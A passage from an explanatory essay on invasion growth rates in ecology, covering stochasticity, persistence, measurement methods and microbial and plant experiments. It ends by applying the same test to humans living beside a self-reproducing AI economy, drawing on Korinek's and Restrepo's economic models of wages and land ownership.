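The growth rate still describes the average correctly. With a birth rate of 1.1 and a death rate of 1.0 per year, a founder has an average of 148 living descendants after fifty years. But about 91 per cent of founders have none by then, and the rest have about 1,600 each on average.

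### Chance among individuals and chance in the weather

The birth-death process includes demographic stochasticity but not environmental stochasticity, such as a late frost that kills most of the seedlings. Pande, Tsubery and Shnerb (2022), in *Quantifying invasibility*, separate the two by how they depend on the number of invaders, n. The variance of the population's change over a given period is

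Vd n + Ve n²

where Vd measures demographic and Ve environmental stochasticity. Dividing by n² gives the variance of per-capita growth, Vd/n + Ve. If Vd is 1 and Ve is 0.04, the demographic part is 0.25 for four invaders, about six times the environmental part. The two are equal at 25 invaders, and at 2,500 the demographic part is only a hundredth of the environmental one.

Extra founders therefore protect an invasion well against demographic stochasticity but less well against bad weather, which affects them all at once. Spreading arrivals over several years helps if the years differ. Suppose a founder has a 40 per cent chance of establishing itself if it arrives in a good year and no chance if it arrives in a bad one. If good and bad years are equally likely and independent, the probability that at least one of five yearly arrivals succeeds is 67 per cent. If the five years are instead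 all good or all bad, with equal probability, it is 46 per cent. *Establishment versus population growth in spatio-temporally varying environments* (Haccou and Serra, 2021) describes earlier results of this kind, in which a limited series of introductions is less likely to succeed when conditions in successive periods are more alike.

The two kinds of chance also threaten established populations differently. Suppose ten annual plants each leave a Poisson-distributed number of offspring with a mean of one. The probability that none leaves any is e^(−10), or about 1 in 22,000 a year. For twenty plants it is about 1 in 485 million. If a species recovers well from low numbers, its expected time to extinction therefore grows roughly exponentially with its population size, as in Högnäs's model.

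Environmental stochasticity removes much of this protection. If half of all years are bad and each bad year halves the population, ten bad years in a row reduce 1,000 individuals to about one. The chance that any given ten years are all bad is 1 in 1,024. A population of 2,000 needs eleven bad years, which has a chance of 1 in 2,048. Doubling the population in this example only halves the risk, so the time to extinction grows as a power of population size, much more slowly than exponentially.

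### Can persistence worsen as the rate rises?

A larger invasion growth rate does not always mean more secure persistence, though ecologists often assume it does. Pande, Fung and colleagues (2020) tested this assumption in *Mean growth rate when rare is not a reliable metric for persistence* by simulating a forest model and the lottery model of two species competing for territories. They varied how strongly the environment fluctuated and how long each set of conditions lasted. Communities with the same invasion growth rate differed in their chance of invasion and their time to extinction, and in some cases both fell as the rate rose.

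The formulas in Dean and Shnerb (2020), in *Stochasticity-induced stabilization in ecology and evolution*, which restates the argument, are enough to rebuild such a case with illustrative numbers. Each year a fraction δ of the adults die, and the rare species produces either e^σ or e^(−σ) times as many young per adult as the common one, with equal probability. When fluctuations are small, its invasion growth rate per generation is about

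σ²(1 − δ)/2

Suppose the species starts at twice the density at which it counts as extinct. Its chance of reaching a much higher density is then about

1 − 2^(−(1 − δ)/δ)

and the expected time to extinction grows as the community size N raised to the power (1 − δ)/δ.

| σ | δ | Invasion growth rate per generation | Chance of invasion | Growth of extinction time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.016 | 94% | N⁴ |
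| 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.064 | 94% | N⁴ |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.040 | 50% | N |

From the top row to the bottom, the invasion growth rate increases by a factor of two and a half, but the chance of invasion falls from 94 to 50 per cent. Doubling the community's size multiplies the extinction time by sixteen in the top row but only by two in the bottom row. Growth measured per year also rises as the chance of invasion falls, increasing about sixfold from 0.003 to 0.020.

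The middle row shows part of the reason. Stronger fluctuations quadruple the rare species' average growth but also quadruple the variance of its random ups and downs. These effects cancel, so the chance of invasion stays the same. In the bottom row, more adults die each year, so fewer remain to carry the species through a bad year. Average growth per generation falls, and the random swings over a generation get larger.

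Dean and Shnerb propose replacing the invasion growth rate with the ratio μ/g, where μ is the rare species' average arithmetic growth and g is half the variance of that growth. The ratio is 5 in the top two rows and 2 in the bottom one. It exceeds one exactly when the invasion growth rate is positive, and both the chance of invasion and the time to extinction increase with it. This holds only when fluctuations are small, and the ratio leaves out demographic stochasticity.

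In *Technical Comment on Pande et al. (2020)*, Ellner, Snyder and colleagues (2020) accepted the reported facts but thought the critique concluded too much from them. In their own lottery model, half the adults die each year, and one species is slightly less fecund on average. When the standard deviation of log fecundity is 0.2, the weaker species has an invasion growth rate of −0.015 and soon dies out. At 0.6 its rate is 0.06, and at 1.5 it is 0.39. Ellner and colleagues concede that this species may persist no better at 1.5 than at 0.6, because it recovers faster from low numbers but also falls to them faster and more often.

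The defence of invasion growth rates as a test for small populations rests on how extinction time changes with community size. When the rate is negative, extinction time grows only with the logarithm of size, so a species that declines by 5 per cent a year lasts about fourteen years longer if it starts with twice as many individuals. When the rate is positive, extinction time grows as a power of size if environmental stochasticity causes most extinctions, and exponentially if demographic stochasticity does. A larger habitat can therefore protect a species only if its invasion growth rate is positive.

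The two groups also disagree about a common use of the rate. Ecologists often calculate it with and without some mechanism, such as two warblers feeding in different parts of a tree, to measure how much the mechanism contributes to coexistence. Pande, Fung and colleagues argued that this comparison cannot measure a contribution to persistence. Ellner and colleagues consider the comparison the right place to start, because a species can persist for long only if something makes its rate positive. They add that extinction times are harder to estimate. In the models without fluctuations, the growth rate can be calculated from average fecundity alone, but extinction risk depends on the whole distribution of offspring numbers.

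Pande, Fung and colleagues replied in *Invasion growth rate and its relevance to persistence* (2020). They agreed that the sign of the invasion growth rate matters but questioned whether its size adds much once the sign is known. Ellner and colleagues still expect populations with larger rates to persist longer in general, and leave open when that relationship does not hold.

Johnson and Hastings take a position in between. They consider the sign of the invasion growth rate more important, but think its size helps determine whether a specific group of individuals will invade. A species with a 9 per cent chance of establishing itself per arrival will probably do so eventually if individuals keep arriving. How soon depends on the immigration rate, and ecologists usually lack good data on it.

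The size of the rate is a more reliable guide when the populations being compared face similar random variation. It is least reliable when fluctuations raise the rate, as in the lottery model.

### Two formulas for the chance of invasion

Pande, Tsubery and Shnerb offer two formulas for the probability that n invaders reach a target number F before they die out. Both need the average growth of a rare population, Vd and Ve, all measured over the dwell time, the period for which conditions typically stay the same before they change. Both formulas have the form

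chance = (1 − (1 + nR)^Q) / (1 − (1 + FR)^Q)

but they calculate R and Q differently. The diffusion formula treats population change as a series of small random steps. If m is the average change per individual over one dwell time, then R = Ve/Vd and Q = 1 − 2m/Ve.

The large-deviations formula allows for larger jumps. It uses the logarithm of population size, so its average change M is the invasion growth rate multiplied by the dwell time, and Ve is the environmental variance of the change in the logarithm. It replaces the real range of possible changes with a jump of fixed size β, either up or down, where β = √(M² + Ve). The jump is upward with probability α = 1/2 + M/(2β), which preserves both the average change and the average squared change. The constants are then

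Q = ln((1 − α)/α)/β and R = −2M/(Q Vd)

Suppose M is 0.05, Vd is 1 and Ve is 0.04, so growth typically varies by 0.2 between periods. Then β is 0.206, α is 0.62, Q is −2.4 and R is 0.042. Ten invaders have a 57 per cent chance of reaching a target of 1,000. The table gives this probability for other group sizes and levels of environmental variation, all with the same invasion growth rate.

| Typical variation in growth between periods | 1 invader | 10 invaders | 100 invaders |
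|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.2 | 9% | 57% | 98% |
| 0.4 | 9% | 47% | 86% |

Environmental variation hardly affects a lone invader, whose fate depends mostly on chance births and deaths. It has more effect on a group of a hundred invaders, which would otherwise almost certainly succeed. Pande, Tsubery and Shnerb conclude that the sign of the invasion growth rate determines the outcome only when the group is much larger than 1/R (about 24 individuals in the second row) and much smaller than the target.

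They tested the formulas on simulations of three models. In the lottery model, they introduced a single invader into a community of 100,000 and simulated its chance of reaching 200 individuals under many combinations of dwell time and strength of fluctuation. The large-deviations formula closely matched the simulated chances, but the invasion growth rate did not track them, and along one series of parameter values it rose while the chance of invasion fell. The large-deviations formula was also accurate in a continuous-time version of the lottery model and in a forest model based on the recruitment of two tropical tree species. The diffusion formula was accurate only when average growth and fluctuations were both small, though it could do better when the available data came from very small populations.

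These tests used simulated populations, which can be counted exactly and for as long as needed. Field data usually cover short periods, and counting errors inflate the estimate of Ve. The formulas also require the environment to change several times during an invasion and the target to be a small part of the whole community.

Small population size also distorts the growth rate. If a population of n individuals has an equal chance of gaining or losing one, the loss reduces its logarithm more than the gain increases it. This lowers the average change in the logarithm from M to about M − Vd/(2n). With M at 0.05 and Vd at 1, a population of ten would appear not to grow, and a population of five would appear to decline.

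### Coexistence times for ninety pairs of plants

Schreiber, Levine and colleagues (2023) asked in *Does deterministic coexistence theory matter in a finite world?* how long pairs of species would coexist if demographic stochasticity were the only threat. They used field data on 18 annual plants from serpentine soils in California. In the original experiment, researchers sowed each species among competitors at different densities and counted the seeds it produced. They used these counts to estimate growth rates and competition coefficients for 90 pairs. Without demographic stochasticity, the model predicts coexistence for 8 pairs and exclusion for the other 82.

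Schreiber and colleagues then gave each plant a random, Poisson-distributed number of offspring with the same average as before. For each pair they calculated the coexistence time, which is the mean time until one species is lost, starting from the pattern of fluctuation the two settle into while both survive. They measured it as the average number of years between losses in simulations that ran for ten million years. Whenever a species died out, the program restarted from a randomly chosen earlier state.

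The sign of the invasion growth rate distinguished short-lived pairs from long-lived ones well. Most of the 82 pairs with a negative rate coexisted for less than five years, and a larger habitat made little difference. For example, if the weaker species' yearly growth factor when rare is 0.8, the coexistence time cannot exceed 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 years. For the eight pairs with two positive rates, coexistence time grew exponentially with community size. Schreiber and colleagues report predicted coexistence times of over 1,000 years even in communities with only ten individuals of the less common species.

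In a model of serpentine soil patches a few square metres across, the lower of the two invasion growth rates explained 60 per cent of the variation in coexistence times among seven pairs of species. Coexistence times could still differ at least tenfold between pairs with similar rates. The smaller of the two equilibrium populations explained 34 per cent of the variation, which was not statistically significant with only seven pairs. An eighth pair was left out because it lost no species in ten million years.

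The two measures together did far better. Schreiber and colleagues built a simpler model in which each species fluctuates independently, with its own invasion growth rate and the population size it has at the joint equilibrium. This model explained more than 99 per cent of the variation. If P1 and P2 are the species' separate persistence times in years, the coexistence time is

P1 P2/(P1 + P2 − 1)

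For persistence times of 1,000 and 100,000 years, this gives about 990 years, so the more vulnerable species almost entirely determines the result.

Population size also complicates the use of niche overlap and the fitness ratio. In two of the seven pairs, the stronger competitor was the rarer species. Increasing its advantage could lengthen coexistence by making that species more numerous, whereas theory based on invasion growth rates alone would predict the opposite.

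Seven pairs is a small sample, but 1,000 randomly chosen sets of parameters gave similar results, with the lower invasion growth rate explaining 82 per cent of the variation. The coexistence times are model predictions, and Schreiber and colleagues note that checking them in nature would probably take hundreds to thousands of generations. The model also leaves out droughts and other bad years, which can remove many individuals at once, so ten plants on a real hillside are probably much less safe than they would be if the 1,000-year prediction held.

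## How invasion growth rates are measured

Ecologists can estimate an invasion growth rate directly or indirectly. In the direct method, they let the resident settle, add a small number of invaders, and count them as their population grows. In the indirect method, they measure how each species grows at a range of densities, fit a population model to the results, and calculate the rate from the model. According to Clark and colleagues, most studies use the indirect method.

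### Adding the invader and counting it

In an invasion experiment, the growth rate is the change in the logarithm of the invader's numbers divided by the elapsed time. The ecologist doesn't need to know what the species compete for or which equations describe their growth. But the resident must have reached its long-run state, the invader must stay rare throughout, and the conditions must represent those the species normally encounter.

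The first counts are often misleading. Organisms may suffer from the move, and a founding group rarely has the mix of ages it will settle into. As in the earlier example with juveniles and adults, its numbers may swing up and down before they grow steadily. Ecologists therefore leave out the first counts, and they stop counting before the invaders are numerous enough to affect the resident or each other.

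Counting errors also matter more when there are few invaders. Suppose 10 invaders become 13 in a week, which is a growth rate of 0.26 a week. If the first count is three too high and the second is three too low, the counts are 13 and 10, and the estimated growth rate is −0.26. If 1,000 invaders became 1,300, the same miscounts would barely change the estimate.

The ideal invader population is therefore large in absolute terms but a tiny fraction of the community, which is easiest to arrange with small organisms. *Signs of stabilisation and stable coexistence* (Broekman, Muller-Landau and colleagues, 2019) lists successful invasion experiments with algae, bacteria, yeast, cyanobacteria and amphipods (small crustaceans). These organisms are also short-lived, so an experiment can continue after the invasion to check that every species persists. Only a longer experiment like this would reveal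 a resident that later excludes a successful invader, as the annual did to the biennial.

### One invader or several

Most invasion experiments make one species rare at a time, but an antibiotic or a drought may make several rare at once. Castledine, Padfield and Buckling (2025), in *Estimates of microbial community stability using relative invader growth rates are robust*, compared the two situations in a community of five soil bacteria. They had previously introduced each species alone into various combinations of the others. In the 2025 study, they introduced two to four species together into the same combinations of residents. The invaders totalled about 160,000 cells, a hundredth of the number of residents.

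After a week, Castledine and colleagues divided each invader's growth rate by that of all the other species combined. If the invader multiplies 100-fold while the others multiply 10-fold, the ratio is ln 100/ln 10 = 2. A ratio above 1 means the invader's share of the community is rising. They used a ratio because every culture starts in fresh medium, where the residents are also growing and have not settled into a long-run state. If the bacteria were repeatedly diluted so that the residents only replaced themselves, an invader with a ratio above 1 would increase.

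An invasion counted as successful if the average ratio over the replicates was significantly above 1. With a single invader, 67 of 70 invasions succeeded, and with several invaders, 56 of 70 did. One species, *Stenotrophomonas*, accounted for 10 of the 14 failures with several invaders, though it had failed only once as a single invader.

| Residents when *Stenotrophomonas* invades | Ratio as the only invader | Ratio with other invaders |
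|---|---|---|
| *Achromobacter* | 2.61 | 1.05 |
| *Achromobacter* and *Ochrobactrum* | 1.85 | 0.68 |
| *Achromobacter* and *Variovorax* | 2.23 | 1.79 |

All three invasions in the right-hand column count as failures. The last is included despite its value of 1.79 because its six replicates varied too much to distinguish that value from 1. Only 3 of the 14 failures had an average below 1, so most are better described as undecided. *Stenotrophomonas* may have suffered from faster-growing invaders or from its own lower numbers, since the invaders shared a fixed total of cells. Castledine and colleagues could not determine which.

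The sizes of the ratios were much less consistent than their signs. When a species' ratio was higher by 1 in a single invasion, its ratio was higher by only about 0.16 when several species invaded together. An ecologist could use single invasions to predict whether most of these bacteria would recover when they invaded together, but not how fast.

### Fitting a model

For species 1 in the running example, the Lotka–Volterra equation gives a per-capita growth rate of

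0.5 − 0.005 N1 − 0.003 N2

An ecologist can estimate these three numbers, and the invasion growth rate itself, without introducing a rare species into an established population, by measuring growth at many combinations of N1 and N2 and fitting a regression. The first number, 0.5, is the intrinsic growth rate r1. Dividing it by 0.005 gives the carrying capacity of 100, and dividing 0.003 by 0.005 gives the competition coefficient of 0.6. The same measurements on species 2 show that it settles at 80 when alone, so the invasion growth rate of species 1 is 0.5 − 0.003 × 80 = 0.26 a year.

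Broekman and colleagues describe an experiment in which Chung and Rudgers grew two dryland grasses at 15 combinations of densities, measured how much biomass each species accumulated, and fitted a competition model. Each species could invade the other when the soil contained microbes from around the plants' roots, but one species could not when those microbes were absent. Ecologists can also use fitted models to study organisms that live too long for an invasion experiment. Adler and colleagues, and later Chu and Adler, estimated how neighbours affected the survival, growth and recruitment of four plant species, then simulated the invasions and found that all the invasion growth rates were positive.

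The indirect route assumes that the model correctly describes how growth changes with density, especially at densities the ecologist has not tested. Suppose a rare invader grows at 0.50 a year with no residents and at 0.24 with 40 residents, but the residents settle at 80. A straight line through the two measurements gives an invasion growth rate of −0.02. The Beverton–Holt model, which Chung and Rudgers used, divides the yearly growth factor by one plus a constant times the number of residents, so each extra resident lowers the growth rate slightly less than the one before. It fits the same two measurements but gives +0.03. Measuring the invader's growth with 80 residents present would show whether the rate is positive or negative.

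Clark and colleagues warn that different models can give different outcomes for the same data, and they advise ecologists to compare several.

### How errors affect the sign

Even with the right model, the coefficients are uncertain. Suppose r1 = 0.5, K1 = 100 and K2 = 80, and an experiment gives a12 = 1.1 ± 0.3.

| a12 | Invasion growth rate of species 1 |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.5 × (1 − 0.8 × 80/100) = 0.18 |
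| 1.1 | 0.5 × (1 − 1.1 × 80/100) = 0.06 |
| 1.4 | 0.5 × (1 − 1.4 × 80/100) = −0.06 |

The best estimate of the growth rate is positive, but the range includes negative values, so the experiment has not determined whether species 1 can invade. The same error would not matter if a12 were 0.6, because the rate would then lie between 0.14 and 0.38. The closer a12 is to the value at which the rate changes sign, here 1.25, the more precise the estimate has to be. The error in a12 would have to fall below 0.15 to exclude a negative rate. Random error usually shrinks with the square root of the number of measurements, so halving the error would take about four times as many plots.

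If 0.3 is a standard error and the errors are normally distributed, the probability that species 1 has a negative rate is about 31 per cent. If species 2 had the same uncertainty, independent of the first, the pair would have only about a 48 per cent chance of passing the test, even though both best estimates are positive.

Errors in the carrying capacities can also change the sign of the rate. If a12 is exactly 1.1 but K1 is really 90 and K2 is 88, the rate is −0.04 instead of 0.06. An error in r1 alone changes the size of the rate but not its sign. These errors are often linked because the estimates come from the same measurements. Clark and colleagues urge ecologists to carry the uncertainty through to the final result. One way is to draw many sets of coefficients that fit the data, calculate both invasion growth rates for each set, and report how often both are positive.

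If both species are denser on rich soil and the model leaves out soil quality, invaders appear to grow well among many residents. The estimated competition coefficient is then too low and the estimated invasion growth rate too high, and measuring more plots does not remove this bias.

### Four yeasts in artificial nectar

In *Species coexistence through simultaneous fluctuation-dependent mechanisms*, Letten, Dhami and colleagues (2018) used a model to calculate invasion growth rates for four yeasts, then let the yeasts compete. These yeasts live in flower nectar and travel between flowers on pollinators. They compete for amino acids, and how fast each can grow depends on the sugar concentration, which differs between flowers.

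Letten and colleagues grew each yeast species alone at three sugar concentrations and eight levels of amino acids, using 1,152 cultures. They fitted growth curves that level off as amino acids increase. They then simulated moving a fifth of the yeast to fresh nectar every two days, with the sugar concentration either constant or alternating between 10 and 50 per cent. They calculated the invasion growth rates from the same model, with the invader's density held at zero.

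None of the six pairs passed the test at a constant sugar concentration, but two did when the concentration alternated: *Metschnikowia reukaufii* with *M. koreensis*, and *M. gruessii* with *Starmerella bombicola*. Letten and colleagues estimated what the fluctuations contributed by recalculating the rates with the sugar conditions shuffled, and again with amino acids at their average level. *M. reukaufii* could invade only because of the storage effect, and *M. koreensis* only because of relative nonlinearity. This breakdown was less certain than the signs of the rates, because *M. reukaufii* no longer needed the storage effect to invade when the researchers used another method to put the invader's and resident's responses on the same scale.

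They then grew the pairs together for 24 days, and the results matched 83 per cent of the predictions. That figure mostly reflects predictions of exclusion, since the model predicted coexistence in only 2 of the 24 combinations of species pair and sugar treatment. In one of those two, *M. reukaufii* and *M. koreensis* coexisted in three of four replicates, and in four of eight when Letten and colleagues repeated the experiment. In the other, *M. gruessii* excluded *S. bombicola*.

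Letten and colleagues suspect that the species in the second pair affected each other in some way besides using up amino acids. Cultures of single species could not have revealed such an effect. In one replicate at a constant 50 per cent sugar, *M. koreensis* nearly disappeared, recovered and then excluded its competitor. They suggest that rapid evolution, which their model left out, may explain this result.

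Spaak and Schreiber later analysed all four yeasts as one community under fluctuating sugar. The invasion graph has a single end state, which contains only two species, each able to invade the other. The model therefore predicts that one of Letten's two coexisting pairs would be lost if all four species were present.

### Why doing better when rare is not enough

Many field studies test for density dependence, where plants do worse among more of their own kind, or for frequency dependence, where a species' growth changes with its share of the community. These are simpler measurements than an invasion growth rate. Broekman and colleagues compared these tests with the conditions for coexistence and found that almost none could establish coexistence.

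Harms and colleagues studied 53 tropical plant species and found that, in every one, seedlings emerged less successfully where more seeds of that species had fallen. This shows that each species limits itself at that stage of life. To tell whether any of the 53 could invade a population of another, one would also have to compare this effect with the species' effects on each other.

Experiments on frequency dependence compare species but usually hold the total number of plants constant. Broekman and colleagues give coefficients for two pairs of species for which such experiments would give misleading results. The table shows the per-capita growth rates in plots with a total of ten plants.

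| Pair | Species | Growth when rare, ten plants in total | Growth when common, ten plants in total | Invasion growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| First | 2 | 0.13 | 0.05 | −0.05 |
| Second | 1 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.05 |
| Second | 2 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.33 |

Growth from rarity counts as an invasion growth rate only if the resident is at its long-run density. In the first pair, species 1 excludes species 2, even though both species grow faster when rare and have positive growth rates then. Alone, species 1 settles at 25 plants, and 25 residents reduce species 2's growth far more than 10 do. The second pair coexists, even though species 1 grows slightly more slowly when rare, which would suggest instability.

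Ecologists can often test for mutual invasibility using existing data from studies of density dependence. If they estimate the growth rate without competitors and the effect of each additional plant, they can calculate all the coefficients and apply the test. They can't do this with experiments that hold the total number of plants constant, because estimating the effect of an additional plant requires varying that number.

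### Slow, mobile and unrepeatable populations

By either route, a reliable estimate needs several kinds of information:

- the long-run state of the resident, which the ecologist must either observe or calculate
- the invader's growth at that state, over its whole life cycle
- the range of conditions the species will meet, and how often each occurs
- an error range narrow enough to settle the sign
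- an independent check on the prediction

Few studies have all of these. In *The Invasion Criterion*, Grainger, Levine and Gilbert (2019) wrote that ecologists had traditionally applied the criterion to a narrow range of systems, and that straightforward methods for testing it "remain underused". Evidence that environmental fluctuations promote coexistence comes from a more varied set of organisms. Schreiber (2021) lists zooplankton, phytoplankton, prairie grasses, desert annuals, tropical trees, sagebrush and nectar yeasts. Clark and colleagues (2025) knew of no meta-analysis of coexistence across different kinds of ecosystem, and noted that most research concerns competitors that stay in one place. There is no good estimate of how often species that live together in nature would pass the test.

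Broekman and colleagues cite an experiment by Kraft and colleagues on 18 species that live in the same landscape. Only 12 of the 102 pairs tested met the conditions for stable coexistence. The remaining pairs may persist because the landscape is more varied than the experiment, or because other species help them coexist.

For long-lived organisms, the main difficulty is time. An invasion experiment with trees could take longer than an ecologist's lifetime. Most field studies of trees measure only one part of the life cycle, such as seedling survival, and an advantage at that stage may disappear later. Broekman and colleagues think a model that covers the whole life cycle "remains a distant dream" for many communities of long-lived or numerous species. The number of competition coefficients grows with the square of the number of species, and one bad estimate can produce a "superspecies" that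 excludes all the others.

A short study may also sample unrepresentative years. The earlier invader, which doubles in good years and shrinks to 0.6 of its size in bad ones, has a long-run growth rate of +0.09 a year. If good and bad years are equally likely, half of all three-year studies will include at least two bad years and estimate the rate at −0.11 or lower, even if every count is perfect. It would take about 175 years of data for the standard error to fall to half the size of the rate. Experiments that create the different conditions can reduce the time needed. Hallett and colleagues, for instance, manipulated rainfall and used the results to fit a model of population growth. An ecologist can then combine growth under each condition with much longer weather records.

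Movement creates a different error, because an animal's departure from the study area looks like a death and its arrival looks like a birth. Clark and colleagues describe a simulated community in which chance eventually eliminates all species but one. In a small part of that community, each species still seems to recover from rarity because individuals keep arriving from outside.

For some populations, ecologists have only a single history, with no replicates and no chance to add or remove individuals. They can fit a model to past numbers, but those numbers may contain little information about competition. If the two species in the running example always stay close to their equilibrium of 74 and 43, both growth rates stay close to zero, and many different sets of coefficients fit equally well. Disturbances help because they move the populations away from equilibrium. Clark and colleagues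 recommend using natural disturbances, or deliberately thinning out a species where possible.

Some researchers want ecologists to check their predictions routinely, for example by fitting a model to part of the data and predicting the rest. A model may pass this check and still give the wrong invasion growth rate if neither species was ever rare while the data were collected.

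## What human growth would depend on beside an established AI population

No human population has ever lived beside an established AI population, so the human growth rate has to be derived from a model rather than estimated from counts. The procedure is the same as for plants or yeasts.

The economist Anton Korinek presents a model that suits this procedure in *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus* (2018). It describes people and machines with the same equations. Each population absorbs resources to maintain itself and to multiply, and each supplies labour. Economists normally record the resources that go to people as consumption and those that go to machines as investment, but in this model they serve the same purpose. A machine here is a unit of AI labour and the hardware it runs on.

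The economy's output in each period is

Y = T^α (Ah Lh + Am Lm)^(1−α)

Lh and Lm are the numbers of humans and machines, and Ah and Am are their productivities. If Am is twice Ah, one machine does the work of two people. T is the fixed supply of a resource such as land or energy. Korinek sets it to 1, and it is land in the examples below. In a competitive market, landowners receive a share α of output and the rest goes to labour as wages. Because land is fixed, doubling the labour force raises output by only 59 per cent when α is 1/3, so income per head falls as the populations grow.

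Each population grows or shrinks according to its members' income. It exactly replaces itself when that income is at the subsistence level, which is sh for humans and sm for machines. For a machine, subsistence covers electricity, repairs and eventual replacement.

### Living on wages alone

Korinek does not calculate invasion growth rates, but they follow from his equations. Machines on their own hold all the land and receive the whole output, so they multiply until output per machine has fallen to sm. Each machine gets (1−α)sm of this as wages and αsm as income from land. Now add a few people who own no land. A person does Ah/Am times as much work as a machine and therefore earns

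(1−α)(Ah/Am) sm

The human invasion growth rate is positive when this wage is above sh, which means that

(1−α) Ah/sh > Am/sm

Each ratio measures how much work a population does per unit of upkeep. When α is 1/3, people must do at least 50 per cent more work per unit of upkeep than machines, because the resident machines also earn income from land. That income lets them multiply beyond the number that wages alone would support, and the extra machines push wages below what an equally efficient newcomer without land would need.

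A few machines entering an economy where humans own all the land must meet the mirror-image condition, (1−α)Am/sm > Ah/sh. Korinek derives the same condition as the point above which adding machines raises the number of people the land can support. The two conditions cannot both hold, because together they would require (1−α)² > 1. People and machines therefore fail the test of mutual invasibility if invaders live on wages alone.

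The table gives each invader's wage as a multiple of its own subsistence level, with α = 1/3 and Ah = sh = 1.

| Am/sm | Human wage beside resident machines | Machine wage beside resident humans | Who can invade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 0.33 | Only humans |
| 1.2 | 0.56 | 0.80 | Neither |
| 2.0 | 0.33 | 1.33 | Only machines |

Only humans can invade when Am/sm is below 0.67, and only machines can when it is above 1.5. Between these values, whichever population holds the land first keeps the other out (founder control). This range exists because the resident collects the land income. As α gets smaller, the range narrows and the outcome approaches that of two species sharing one resource, where the more efficient species wins.

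Korinek (2019), in *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents (AIAs)*, uses horses as an example of a population in this position. Horses and people lived in symbiosis for centuries, until tractors made horses useless on farms. Horses owned no land, so they had no other income once their work was worth less than the cost of keeping them.

### Who owns the land

At Am = 2 and sm = 1, a person living beside resident machines earns a wage of 0.33, a third of what they need to subsist, and must get the other 0.67 elsewhere. One possible source is a secure right for people to 1 per cent of the land income, however few of them remain. The machine economy produces 4 units, compared with 1 unit in a human-only economy, and a third of the 4 units is land income, so the human share is 0.0133. This supports 0.0133/0.67 = 0.02 people, or about 2 per cent of the population of 1 that a human-only economy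 would support.

With half as many people, each would receive 1.33 from land plus the wage of 0.33, a total of 1.67 times subsistence, and the population would grow. The human invasion growth rate is therefore positive. Machines can still invade an economy of humans, so the pair now passes the test. A secure share of land works like a food supply that only one of two competitors can use.

The next table gives the long-run numbers for other shares, with the human-only population as 1.

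| Human share of land income | Humans | Machines |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 4.00 |
| 1% | 0.02 | 3.96 |
| 10% | 0.19 | 3.61 |
| 50% | 0.81 | 2.18 |
| 100% | 1.19 | 0.59 |

In the last row, the land supports 19 per cent more people than it could without machines, even though the human wage covers only half of subsistence and income from land covers the other half. The machines earn exactly their upkeep. Korinek describes this state as one where people own everything, including the machines, or as one where the machines are "emancipated but broke".

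Rising machine productivity lowers the human wage but makes land more valuable. If Am is 10 instead of 2, the wage beside machines covers 7 per cent of subsistence, but a 1 per cent share of land supports 35 per cent of the human-only population. If Am is 20, the same share supports 137 per cent. People could also work their own land without machines. One per cent of the land would then support 1 per cent of the human-only population, however productive the machines elsewhere became.

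Korinek reaches a bleaker conclusion for economies with many goods in which machine productivity keeps rising. Human wages and numbers both shrink towards zero unless one of three conditions holds:

- Humans keep all the property, and machines have no property rights.
- Machines have no use for the fixed resources that go into what people consume.
- Human labour is essential for producing something that machines cannot do without.

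The second condition is like that of two species living on separate resources. It would be hard to meet because land and energy are useful for almost anything. Under the third condition, machines depend on people as a predator depends on its prey. This condition fails if AI systems can do all human work.

A secure partial share of the land prevents human extinction in the example above, but it is not on Korinek's list, probably because nothing in an ordinary market keeps the share fixed. In *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy*, Korinek (2018) names superior productivity and greater patience as ways machines could accumulate resources under existing property rights. If people sold 1 per cent of their remaining land each year, the population it supports would shrink by about 1 per cent a year and halve about every 70 years. The policies Korinek lists include a regular subsistence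 income for people and property rights restricted to humans.

### Whether wages would cover subsistence

People without property depend on wages, and economists disagree about how far wages would fall. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, divide work into small tasks and rank them by how much computing a machine needs to do them. Machines can do every task below a rising threshold, and only people can do the rest. Automation raises wages at first by making the economy more productive, but it also pushes them down by crowding workers into fewer tasks. Investment supports wages because labour is scarcer when there is more capital for each worker.

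If some tasks always remain for people, wages depend on whether automation or investment is faster. With the values from Korinek and Suh's simulations, wages keep growing as long as the share of tasks reserved for people falls by less than 18 per cent a year. If the share falls by 1 per cent a year, wages grow by about 2 per cent. If it falls by more than 18 per cent, wages fall to what a unit of capital earns and stay there.

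If machines can eventually do every task, wages collapse no matter how much people save. In the simulation where machines reach that point in twenty years, wages end at about 36 per cent of their starting level. Society could prevent the collapse by reserving enough work for people, such as that of priests and judges.

These results assume that people can produce more of everything except labour. When Korinek and Suh add a resource in fixed supply, such as minerals, it limits how much capital is worth accumulating, and automation always outpaces accumulation eventually. The long-run wage is then 0.14 in the model's units, compared with 0.5 after full automation without the fixed resource. A worker and a unit of capital do the same work at this stage, so regardless of what a person needs to live, the worker earns only the yearly cost of owning that unit, which is 4 per cent of its price as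 a return to savers plus 10 per cent for wear.

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, is more optimistic. He assumes that computers can eventually do all work and that the supply of computing grows without limit. Workers then earn at most the value of the computing that would replace them. If the computing that would replace a cook rents for 60 dollars a day, no cook can earn more than 60 dollars a day. Wages do not fall towards zero, although labour's share of total income does as the economy grows.

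Restrepo also argues that total wages would be at least as high as before AI. If a representative group of workers withdrew into a zone without AI and worked as people did before, then with constant returns to scale they would produce as much per head as they used to. If they had been earning less than that in the AI economy, their departure would raise total output, which cannot happen if the economy is already using its workers efficiently. Because wages supported the population before AI, they would still do so on average, though workers in some occupations could fall below subsistence.

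The argument works only if labour and computing are the sole scarce resources. Workers who withdrew would also need land, and would have to compete with the AI economy for it. Restrepo acknowledges this but replies that AI would help expand the supply of land and energy, and that even if it did not, the sum of wages and land income would still rise. That rise would protect people only if they owned the land. Restrepo assumes they do, writing that "we own these other factors just as we own labor".

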